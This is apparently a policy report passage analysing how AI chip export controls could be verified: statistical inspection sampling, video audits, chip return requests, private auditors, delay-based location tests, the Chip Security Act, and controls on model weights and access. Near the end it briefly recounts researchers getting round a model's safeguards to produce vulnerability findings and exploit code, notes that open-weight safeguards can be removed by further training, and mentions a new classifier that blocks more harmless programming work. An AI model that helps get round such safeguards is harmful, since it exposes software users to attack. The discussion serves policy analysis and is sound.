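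Suppose that 5% of the chips on the list are missing. Each serial number picked at random then has a 95% chance of belonging to a chip that is present. The chance that 59 picks in a row all turn out to be present is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

So 59 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. That chance depends heavily on the share of chips missing but hardly at all on the size of the site, so 59 checks work about as well for 100,000 chips as for 2,000.

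| Share of listed chips missing | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap | Chance that 59 checks find one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 29 | 99.8% |
| 5% | 59 | 95% |
| 1% | 299 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6% |

A small share of the chips at a very large site can still provide a lot of computing power. At a data centre with 100,000 H200s, 1% is 1,000 chips, which is more than the 760 or so at which BIS's remote-access control begins. An inspector who checked 59 chips there would probably miss all 1,000.

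The calculation also assumes that chips go missing one at a time, but smugglers are more likely to take whole servers. An inspector might save time by picking eight servers and reading all 64 chips inside. If 5% of the servers are gone, the inspector has only a 34% chance of picking a missing one, and would have to pick 59 servers to get back to 95%.

### The list and the stand-ins

An inspector who checks only the chips in the racks cannot find out which ones are missing, so the sample has to be drawn from a list. That list has to come from someone other than the operator, who could leave diverted chips off it. BIS holds export filings and licence applications, but these show how many chips exporters shipped or BIS approved over time, not how many a site holds today. Validated data-centre end users already have to keep an inventory log, but general record-keeping rules do not require one,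 so Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending the requirement to other buyers.

Even an honest site will be missing some of the listed chips if the list is old. A study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, cited by Avellar and Grunewald, found that staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. If the list is a year old, an inspector who checks 59 serial numbers at an honest site has about a 23% chance of finding at least one chip missing. Inspectors therefore need repair records too, and should treat a single missing chip as a reason to ask questions.

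The inspector must also be able to tell a real chip from a replica. If the inspector recognises a replica only half the time, the chance that 59 checks expose a site with 5% replicas falls from 95% to 78%. In practice it could fall much further. A replica good enough to fool an inspector once will probably fool the same inspector every time, so extra checks add little.

Prosecutors in *Liaw* allege that the defendants staged an inspection with such replicas. Avellar and Grunewald respond that inspectors should examine labels for tampering, test whether equipment works and check the identity of their guides. The strongest test is to switch on a chip and verify its identity with its built-in cryptographic key. This takes longer than reading a label, so they suggest reading serial numbers first and using the key for confirmation. Their "high" rating for on-site inspection seems justified only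 if inspectors do this.

Inspectors can also visit the wrong places. The International Atomic Energy Agency's early inspections concentrated on individual facilities, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency later began to consider everything it knew about a state's nuclear capabilities. Officials monitoring chips could similarly combine inspections with sales records, customs data and information about power supplies to detect an undeclared warehouse.

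### Inspection by video

Video inspection costs less than sending an auditor. Fixed cameras can watch the racks, as cameras in tamper-evident housings already do for nuclear material. Alternatively, a site employee can carry a camera while a remote auditor tells them where to go and which server to open.

Avellar and Grunewald worry most about fake video generated by AI in real time. They propose that each camera sign its footage with a cryptographic certificate, so the auditor knows which device produced it, and that every camera be in view of another. An auditor can also make unpredictable requests, such as asking staff to hold up a code. Laser scanners around the racks would give an independent record of movement, and a cheat would have to fake that record and the video at the same time.

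These measures can show that the video is live, but not that the equipment in it is real. Replicas may be harder to detect on video than on site, because the auditor cannot lift one or look closely at its label. A video inspection therefore also needs the powered-on identity test. Video inspections are probably most useful for checking that nothing has changed since an inspector last visited in person.

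### Asking for chips back

In a random return request, the owner sends chips to inspectors, who would usually visit the site. BIS or an auditor picks serial numbers at random, and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there check that the chips are genuine and send them back. If a chip does not arrive, BIS investigates. Nobody uses this method for export controls today.

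Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden would be small because data centres already replace failed chips, and returns would add only a small fraction to that work. This holds at very large sites or with very few requests, but at the replacement rate they cite, a site with 2,000 chips replaces about nine a year, so 59 requests would be more than six times its usual number of replacements. BIS could reduce the disruption by lending replacements from a reserve stock, as they suggest.

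Far fewer requests might still deter diversion. If 5% of a site's chips are missing, three requests have a 14% chance of including at least one missing chip. That is above the 10% chance at which diversion stopped being profitable in the earlier example, though it would not deter a shell company.

The short deadline is also a weaker safeguard than it seems. A flight from southern China to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours, so an organised smuggler might get a chip back in time if its new owner agreed to give it up. This would be harder if a well-known courier collected the chip from the data centre. The "high" rating is generous for a method that nobody has tried. A trial at a few sites in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, where Avellar and Grunewald would begin, could show whether the method deserves it.

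BIS would need a central registry of chips and their owners to choose which serial numbers to check. The registry would also help every other inspector, but BIS would have to protect it. An intruder could use it to learn where the chips are and, if able to edit it, might delete the records of missing chips. MeriTalk reported that when the Commerce Department's inspector general simulated cyberattacks on BIS, the bureau did not notice them until the testers deliberately set off alerts.

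### Audits of sellers and cloud companies

An audit of a seller's KYC checks examines whether the seller asked the questions that BIS's guidance requires and followed up on red flags. The seller would submit a report from an accredited auditor or screening platform for each customer that bought more than a set number of chips in a year. BIS software would compare these reports with licences and shipment records to find customers with missing reports, and officials would read the high-risk reports.

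Such an audit can catch a seller that tells its staff not to ask, but it is less likely to catch a customer that lied convincingly. Who chooses the auditor also matters, as the allegedly "friendly" auditor in *Liaw* suggests.

Combining several tools helps less than it might seem, because the tools can share the same weakness. Three checks that each caught 30% of diversions would together catch about 66% if they were independent. Avellar and Grunewald are right that obstacles add up for the smuggler, but they acknowledge that most of their tools rely to some degree on material from the exporter or the chip's owner. If the KYC file, the document check and the inspection all start from the same false customer record, all three may miss the diversion.

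Audits of cloud companies deal with chips that stay where they are. The company collects its allocation logs and bills and calculates how much computing each customer did:

Operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

For example, 700 H200s running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed for 30 days would perform about 7 × 10²³ operations. The company adds up each customer's jobs and compares the total with the hours it billed. An auditor could also compare the billed hours with the site's capacity. A data centre with 2,000 chips has 1.44 million chip-hours in 30 days. If it billed for 1.2 million, the auditor would ask whether the other 240,000 were idle and could check power records for evidence.

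This formula does not quite fit the November 2026 rule, which BIS issued after Avellar and Grunewald wrote. The rule limits the computing power a customer can use at one time, while the formula measures the total computing done. A customer renting 700 H200s for a year does far more computing than one renting 1,000 for a month, but only the second exceeds 12 million TPP. Auditors checking compliance would need to know the most chips each customer had at any one time.

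Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information about suspicious patterns, as banks do to detect fraud, so that they can catch customers that split their work between providers. The companies would be telling competitors about their own customers, so BIS might have to run the exchange.

### How much BIS can check

In fiscal 2025, BIS completed 54 pre-licence checks and 1,786 checks after delivery, which it calls post-shipment verifications. These 1,840 checks covered 73 countries and all controlled goods, from machine tools to chemicals. Officers stationed at American embassies and consulates carried out about 88% of them.

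Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that BIS had 25 enforcement officials overseas and that its enforcement resources were "spread too thin". If the number was the same in fiscal 2025, each official averaged about 65 checks that year. Malaysia alone has 117 approved data-centre projects, and at that rate visiting each once a year would occupy almost two officials full time. This assumes a data centre takes no longer to check than an ordinary shipment, but finding 59 servers and switching them on would surely take longer.

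The number of officers abroad has grown from a low base. *US Senate finds Commerce Department's efforts to enact bans and sanction inadequate* (Tom's Hardware) reports that an earlier Senate investigation counted only 11 worldwide.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General has also found weaknesses in how BIS manages the checks it does make. Its *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong. BIS managers did not consistently make sure that staff carried out the verifications or that supervisors reviewed the results on time, according to Salehi's *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (2026). The inspector general recommended that supervisors track each verification until it closes and confirm that a bad result leads to an investigation, and BIS agreed. A month earlier, the office's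 *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) found that BIS also needed to strengthen its checks under the Russia and Belarus controls.

Salehi also reports that BIS verifies less than 1% of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year. If a diverter had a 1% chance of being caught, the loss from being caught would have to be 99 times the gain to deter diversion in the inspection game. For the firm that gains $150,000 from a diversion, that is almost $15 million. BIS does not choose shipments at random, so the chance is higher for a suspicious buyer, but a careful smuggler tries not to look suspicious.

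### What more money would buy

The administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, up from $235 million the year before, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. The enforcement unit's budget would rise from $122 million to $301 million, and its positions from 299 to 669. Enforcement officials overseas would increase from 25 to 65. If the workload per official stayed the same, they could carry out about 4,200 checks a year.

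That would be a large improvement, but most of the new staff would work in the United States. The request includes 290 more enforcement agents, 57 people to generate leads and prosecute cases, and 38 engineers who can give expert evidence on controlled technology, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. Investigators based in the United States can follow payments and emails, but they cannot physically count chips in places such as Johor.

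BIS has not always spent its money on finding diverted chips either. Its funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, but GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BIS spent most of the recent increase on the Russia controls and a new office for technology supply chains. BIS also had no long-term plan for how many staff it needed, so Congress has little basis for judging whether 65 officials abroad is the right number.

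Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told a House subcommittee that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Civil and criminal penalties in BIS cases did rise from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but one settlement with Cadence accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties that year. Large fines come from established companies that can pay them, so officials who had to cover their own costs would have a reason to pursue those companies and neglect shell companies in Southeast Asia.

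### Private auditors

BIS could also delegate inspections to private auditors. In March 2026, Onni Aarne and Grunewald proposed in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* that importers of certain goods be required to hire an auditor accredited by BIS. Under BIS supervision, the auditors would be responsible for detecting diversion through site visits and other methods. Because they would work for profit, they would have a reason to find cheaper ways to inspect. The importers' fees would also let the number of inspections grow with the chip trade, whatever Congress decides about BIS's budget.

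An auditor who reports a client may lose that client. Suppose that an importer pays $100,000 a year and the auditor expects to keep the contract for ten years, so keeping quiet about missing chips is worth $1 million. If BIS repeats one audit in 20 and always discovers a cover-up in the audits it repeats, the inspection game implies that the auditor must stand to lose at least $19 million if caught for honesty to be in its financial interest.

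Aarne and Grunewald answer that auditors would depend on BIS for accreditation. An audit firm that lost it would lose all its clients. A firm with 200 contracts of this size, worth $20 million a year in total, would therefore be foolish to risk them all for the sake of one. A small firm with a single large client would have much less to lose, so BIS should prefer firms with many clients. But if only two or three firms did most of the work, BIS might hesitate to disqualify one.

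Evidence from the clothing industry suggests that what auditors report depends on whom they work for. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, compared four ways a global clothing brand found auditors to inspect its suppliers' working conditions. The brand's own employees recorded more violations than outside auditors. The comparison with chips is loose, since factory inspectors do not usually look for counterfeit equipment. But an auditor hired by a chip importer, unlike the brand's employees, would not answer to the party that wants the information.

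BIS could keep audits privately funded and remove most of the conflict of interest by choosing the auditors itself. Importers would pay into a common fund, BIS would assign auditors at random, and importers could not dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome report. An auditor would then gain very little from staying silent about a violation, unless bribed, so a much smaller penalty would be enough to deter it. Importers could no longer shop for a low price, so BIS would have to set the fees.

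BIS would still need staff to accredit the private audit firms and repeat some of their audits. But if it repeated one audit in 20, 1,000 repeat visits could support 20,000 private audits, more than ten times the number of end-use checks it completed in fiscal 2025. The auditors would also need permission to work in each country. Singapore has let American officials inspect a company there and might accept private auditors too. China has little reason to give a private firm more freedom than it gives American officials.

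## Testing chips that report their own location

If a chip could show where it was, an inspector could check it from another country, without entering the data centre or asking the owner to send the chip to an embassy. Delay-based location verification tests a chip's location by measuring how long the chip takes to answer a message. Advanced AI chips already contain the main component for this test, a secret key that identifies each chip.

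### How the test works

The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret key, a long number that the chip's owner should not be able to read. A matching public key lets anyone check the chip's digital signature but not produce one. The test has four steps:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip uses its secret key to sign the number and sends the signature back.
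3. The server stops the timer and uses the public key to check that this chip signed this number.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The random number prevents the owner from preparing a reply in advance, and the signature prevents another machine from answering in the chip's place.

Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, and they have to travel both ways:

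Greatest distance = 200 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply that reaches a Singapore server within 4 milliseconds comes from a chip no more than 400 km away. That range includes Johor and Kuala Lumpur but not China. Even Hainan island is about 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take about 20 milliseconds. A smuggler with a chip in Shenzhen could use a computer in Singapore to relay the message, but the message would still have to travel to Shenzhen and back, which takes at least 26 milliseconds.

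A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location, because the network may be congested or the route indirect. The owner can also delay the reply, but cannot make it travel faster than light. The test can therefore confirm that a chip is in an approved area, but it cannot show that a missing chip is in China.

Some radio links and special fibres carry signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond. A cautious inspector would use that speed, which widens the 4-millisecond circle to a radius of 600 km. This makes no practical difference when measuring from Singapore, but it leaves hardly any margin when measuring from closer to China.

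| Landmark server | Nearest Chinese province | Slowest reply that rules out China (ordinary fibre) | Slowest reply that rules out China (fastest links) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan, about 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |
| Bangkok | Yunnan, about 830 km | 8 ms | 5.5 ms |
| Taipei | Fujian, about 170 km | 1.7 ms | 1.1 ms |
| Hanoi | Guangxi, about 140 km | 1.4 ms | 0.9 ms |

An honest operator's data centre in Hanoi could easily fail a 1.4-millisecond test because its routers add delay or because the chip takes time to sign. Each millisecond spent signing adds 100 km to the circle's radius. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining measurements from several servers, so that the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. The Chinese city of Nanning is within 400 km of Hanoi but not of Vinh, which is further south in Vietnam. A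 chip that answered servers in both Hanoi and Vinh within 4 milliseconds could not be in Nanning.

The test is fairly well suited to the countries that BIS singled out in November 2026 (Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil), because they are all far from China. But the circle around Singapore also contains parts of Malaysia and Indonesia, so the test could not show that a chip had moved from Johor to a nearby Indonesian island, even though that move might need a licence.

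### Prototype, costs and Nvidia's software

A rudimentary version of the test already works on Nvidia's H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald. This shows that existing hardware can support the test, but not how often, across thousands of busy data centres, it would fail chips that had reported their location correctly.

Estimates put the cost of developing the firmware, the built-in software that runs the chip, at less than $1 million, and the cost of a network of landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher figure is about a tenth of the $122 million that BIS's enforcement unit had before its requested increase. The estimates do not include investigators to follow up when chips fail to respond, who could cost far more than the servers.

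Nvidia announced its own software in December 2025, starting with the Blackwell generation of chips, which includes the B200. The software estimates a chip's location from the communication delay between the chip and servers that Nvidia runs. Customers choose whether to install it. Huang told senators a year later that Nvidia had deployed the software, called Fleet Intelligence, "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". He did not say how many customers used it or whether it had detected any smuggling.

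Smugglers will not choose to install tracking software, so an optional product can mostly help honest operators show that they are complying. The software would be more useful if sellers or BIS made it a condition of supply, because refusing it would then be grounds for suspicion. BIS would also need to receive the results directly. Otherwise Nvidia would run the test, hold the evidence and decide whether to report its own customers.

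### What the test cannot see

The test works only once a chip is installed and connected to a network, so it cannot check chips on ships or in warehouses. In *United States v. Liaw*, the buyer did not need to switch on the servers before allegedly sending them to China.

A missing reply can still be informative. If the buyer had been required to connect every chip within 60 days of delivery, BIS would have known by the summer of 2025 that thousands of chips sold that spring had never reported, because the alleged replicas could not have replied. But the buyer could have connected the real servers for a day before shipping them, so the rule would have to require repeated tests.

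Chips may also fail to report for innocent reasons, including repairs, power failures and being kept as spares. BIS would need a list of which chips should be reporting, a deadline for explaining missing reports, and someone to visit when the explanation was poor. The test could help BIS's few overseas officials choose which sites to inspect.

The test largely can't cover chips already in China, because their owners have no reason to install new firmware or let a foreign server contact the chips. A chip in Johor also passes the test even if its user is in Beijing, so the test doesn't prevent renting, which ChinaTalk estimated was China's largest source of computing power at the end of 2025.

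Extracting a chip's secret key would defeat the test, since a cheap computer in Singapore could then sign replies for a chip in Shenzhen. If attackers had to open each chip to get its key, they would have to repeat a delicate operation 10,000 times for a shipment of 10,000 chips, but a software flaw might expose the keys of a whole product line at once. Attackers could also take over a landmark server and falsify its measurements.

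Avellar and Grunewald describe several of these attacks, yet they give the test their "high" rating, even against organisations linked to a state. That rating seems right against a broker with a warehouse and a few employees, but it is optimistic against a government with a good chip laboratory.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of verification. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) in May 2025. That version would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to make sure that every covered chip had a location verification mechanism. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the *Chip Security Act* page on the tracking site wtfvote.us.

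The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia representatives told Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. The working prototype makes his account plausible.

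The bill became much more flexible as it advanced. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a text in June for the annual defence bill. It would give the department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad, but it accepts several kinds:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular statements from an American company, or another that the department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
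- delay tests using a landmark server
- other methods that show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chips to a country of concern

The department could therefore carry out this version of the law without running any delay tests. It could also vary the requirements by region and company. An American cloud company that keeps control of its chips in Johor might only have to certify that they are there, while a Malaysian competitor might have to run the tests or admit auditors.

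Two other provisions could matter as much as the tests. The department could keep a record of every covered chip's location and current end user, and require companies to supply the information. Inspectors now lack such a central list. The department would also have to recommend to Congress whether importing countries should get easier access to chips with these mechanisms. The recommendation would not guarantee easier access, but it raises the possibility of a reward for accepting the checks, which BIS's summary of its November 2026 rule did not offer.

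House and Senate negotiators released the text of the defence bill on 8 December (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). It includes the Chip Security Act and two other bills on exports to China, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). As of 9 December, both chambers still had to vote on it. The negotiators may have changed the June wording, but The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that criticism of Huang from both parties pushed lawmakers to back the package. If the June timetable survives and the president signs the bill this month, the requirement would be due by the end of 2027.

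### China's suspicions about the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 chip. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to enter or control a device. The regulator pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies as mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either technology.

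Lawmakers had in fact called for this. The Chip Security Act had been before the House since May, and that month Foster told Reuters he wanted to prevent chips from starting up without a proper licence.

Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued publicly that a deliberate backdoor or kill switch would give hackers a weakness to exploit.

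The two positions conflict less than they seem to. The H20 is from the same hardware generation as the H100, which the prototype runs on, so it probably contains the kind of key that a location test needs. But a key that signs messages does not let anyone send the chip commands, and an owner can stop the test by disconnecting the chip. Nvidia could therefore truthfully say that the H20 had no backdoor, and the regulator could still reasonably worry that the US government might one day make Nvidia use the chip's features differently.

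Buyers mostly fear later updates. A modern chip accepts only firmware that its designer has signed, so the company that adds a location test this year could add a remote shutdown next year. The United States could then disable chips that a buyer had already paid for, which would alarm a country that depends on them far more than letting the United States see where they are.

Huizenga's June text does not settle this fear. It says that nothing in the section directs the department to require a kill switch or "geofencing", which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. That wording does not forbid the department to require a kill switch. Within two years the department would also have to study ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of the chips, and it could then require stronger mechanisms. A plain ban on remote shutdown would take a possible enforcement tool away from the United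 States, but it would give buyers a promise they could point to.

Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers they thought likely to be diverted to China. These trackers follow the servers in transit, which the delay test does not. They also give a Chinese buyer good reason to doubt a seller's promise that the declared features are the only ones present.

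Buyers in other countries may have similar doubts. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that rushed and unproven features risked "undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies", according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Because of the H20 dispute, that warning has more support than the association's doubts about feasibility. The association represents companies that would have to pay for the checks and might lose sales. GeoComply, which publicly backed the bill, also has a commercial interest because it sells location checks.

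### Designs that reveal less

One way to reassure buyers is to limit what the test reveals. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), which proposes pairing AI chips with secure processors, suggests that the device add its own delay. A chip 30 km from the Singapore server could reply in 0.3 milliseconds, which would show that it is within 30 km. If it delays the reply so that it arrives after 4 milliseconds, the reply shows only that the chip is within 400 km. The exporter still knows that the chip is outside China but cannot tell which building it is in.

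The proposal goes further by letting the device do the timing. The device contacts the landmark server, works out its own position and reports only that it is "in an allowable area", so the server never receives the measurement. This protects the buyer's privacy, but the exporter has to trust the clock and software of a device in the buyer's hands.

Open specifications would partly address the fear of hidden functions. When Nvidia announced its software, it said that it planned to publish the code for the part customers install, and that this part could read information from a chip but not change how the chip worked. Customers could compile the published code themselves and compare the result with what Nvidia supplied. They still could not see what the chip's firmware did, and published code cannot show that a chip's tens of billions of transistors include no hidden functions.

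To trust these chips, both sides would have to examine the hardware. They could choose chips at random from a shipment, and each side's laboratory could take half of them apart. A small separate processor that only answered location tests would be much easier to examine than a whole GPU. The two governments could also each run a landmark server and require chips to reply quickly to both. Neither government could then fake a passing result alone, though either could cause a false alarm by delaying its own messages.

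Protecting the key physically creates a harder problem. The key is safest inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it, and designers of secure processors have considered such enclosures. But a buyer already worried about kill switches would then own a chip that could destroy itself, perhaps by mistake during a repair. Erasing only the key would be a better compromise, because the chip would keep working but the owner would have to explain why it could no longer pass a location test.

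### Location tests between rivals

An agreement between the United States and China would require verifying much more than the location of chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how governments could locate AI chips, check that nobody is using them for a large training run, and confirm that a model submitted for evaluation is genuine. They conclude that verifying many such agreements is probably feasible, but only with substantial political will and some cooperation from the countries being monitored.

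Inspectors would locate chips by tracking them and their supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres. They could start immediately by counting declared chips and installing cameras. Chips could report only their general area, which eases the conflict between transparency and security. But they would first need better protection, since the opponent would now be a state that could assign its best engineers to extracting keys.

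A state might not need to extract the keys from finished chips. China makes many of its own AI chips, and a government with power over the factory could copy every key before the chips left. Any computer with a copied key could then answer location checks in place of the chip. Beijing would suspect the same of Nvidia. Each side would therefore want to watch the other create the keys, inside factories that hold some of the other side's most valuable industrial secrets.

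A chip's location also does not show what it is computing. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre could keep records of its computations and let inspectors rerun a sample of them in a facility that both sides trust. They admit that such a facility would be hard to create. It would have to prevent each government from learning the other's model designs from the samples.

They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. In one of their examples, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a slow link to everything else. A finished model can run on such a group because only text has to go in and out. Training a large model across many groups would require moving far more data between them. If the model has 100 billion learned numbers of two bytes each, one full update is 200 gigabytes. Sending that update over a link carrying one gigabit per second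 would take about 27 minutes, and sending 100,000 updates would take about five years. Inspectors could check the cables and network equipment without reading any code.

This limit would weaken if developers learned to compress the updates or send them less often. Such advances would also let many small sites work together, and Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors might then have to monitor quite small data centres. An agreement that relied on link speeds would need regular revision, much as BIS has had to revise its chip thresholds.

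An importing country might accept one-way checks in exchange for chips, as G42 has begun to do. China is unlikely to accept them in an agreement between equals. Under such an agreement, chips in Virginia and Texas would also have to respond to a Chinese landmark server. Huizenga's June text would not prepare for that, because it exempts every chip inside the United States.

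## Controls on AI models and on access to them

A location test works for a chip because the chip can be in only one place, but anyone who has a model's weights can copy them to thousands of places at almost no cost. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights is a one-terabyte file, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A link carrying 10 gigabits per second can send it abroad in about 13 minutes. By comparison, servers holding 10,000 H100s weigh about 160 tonnes. Customs officers can seize diverted chips, but seizing a copied file achieves little if the thief has another copy.

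Most people never receive the weights of the strongest models, because the provider keeps them on its own or a partner's servers. Users send requests and get answers. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that developers cannot recall these open-weight models and that users can bypass the built-in safeguards, for instance by training the model further.

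| | Chip in a foreign data centre | Closed model run by its provider | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a user copy it? | No | Only by stealing the weights | Yes |
| Who can see how people use it? | The data-centre operator | The provider | Whoever runs the copy |
| Can the seller stop its use later? | Usually not | Yes, within a day | No |

Copied weights still need chips to run on, so chip controls limit what a thief or a foreign government can do with them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints.

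### The AI Diffusion Rule's licence for weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created a new heading in the EAR, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. An H100 running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so 20,000 of them would need nearly five months to reach the threshold. Such a run would use about 25 times the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. A developer can therefore train a very capable model without approaching 10²⁶ operations, and usually only the developer knows exactly how many were used.

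BIS excluded published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* observes that this left most open-source development outside the controls. A company would have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil, but not to post them publicly online.

US courts might strike down a licence requirement for publishing model weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) finds that recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

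The rule also did not restrict the use of a closed model over the internet. While the rule was still in the regulations but not enforced, the Commerce Department used a private letter to impose a much broader restriction on two models.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic, an American AI company, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

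Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required the company from then on to have a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. This applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Both were offline by the next day, according to Bloomberg Government.

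Anthropic and the government disagree about whether the danger justified the order. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It later reported that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could produce the same exploit. If those results are correct, the order did not keep the demonstrated capability from foreign attackers, who could get it from a Chinese model. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong commercial interest in the result.

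A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns (Lawrence, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Neither Lutnick's letter nor Kessler's testimony set out that evaluation, so outsiders cannot compare it with Anthropic's tests. The secrecy also encouraged some observers to suspect that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply chain risk in February.

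Lutnick lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June he exempted certain trusted partners of Mythos 5, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, but left the restriction on Fable 5 in place. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore returned first, presumably because the government knew who would use it. In a third letter, on 30 June, Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July.

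By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also stops harmless programming work more often than before. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and computing power for government research.

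### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter cited two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in the 2018 export control statute, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, in the EAR, lets BIS inform a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

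BIS sends companies such "is-informed" letters fairly regularly, often about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the method as ordinary but its breadth in this case as unprecedented. A provision aimed at the military intelligence services of a few countries cut off users in Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

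The government also has to show that using a model is an export. Under the EAR, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reason to doubt that Anthropic releases either, because users see the model's answers but not its weights, design or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release. Its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 also treated the use of software over a network as outside the rules.

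According to the essay, the government will probably argue that users can extract a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, so that giving access is equivalent to a release. The essay replies that the EAR do not treat giving a foreign national a finished program as a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. It would be odd to treat a model's answers more strictly, since they reveal far less about how the model works. The provision on emerging technologies does not avoid the problem, because the controls it allows also apply to exports, re-exports and transfers.

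BIS's November rule on rented chips is easier to reconcile with its old opinions than the June letter is, because the rule does not classify the renting itself as an export. The courts may never settle the question for models, because the department withdrew the licence requirement a week after the lawsuit began.

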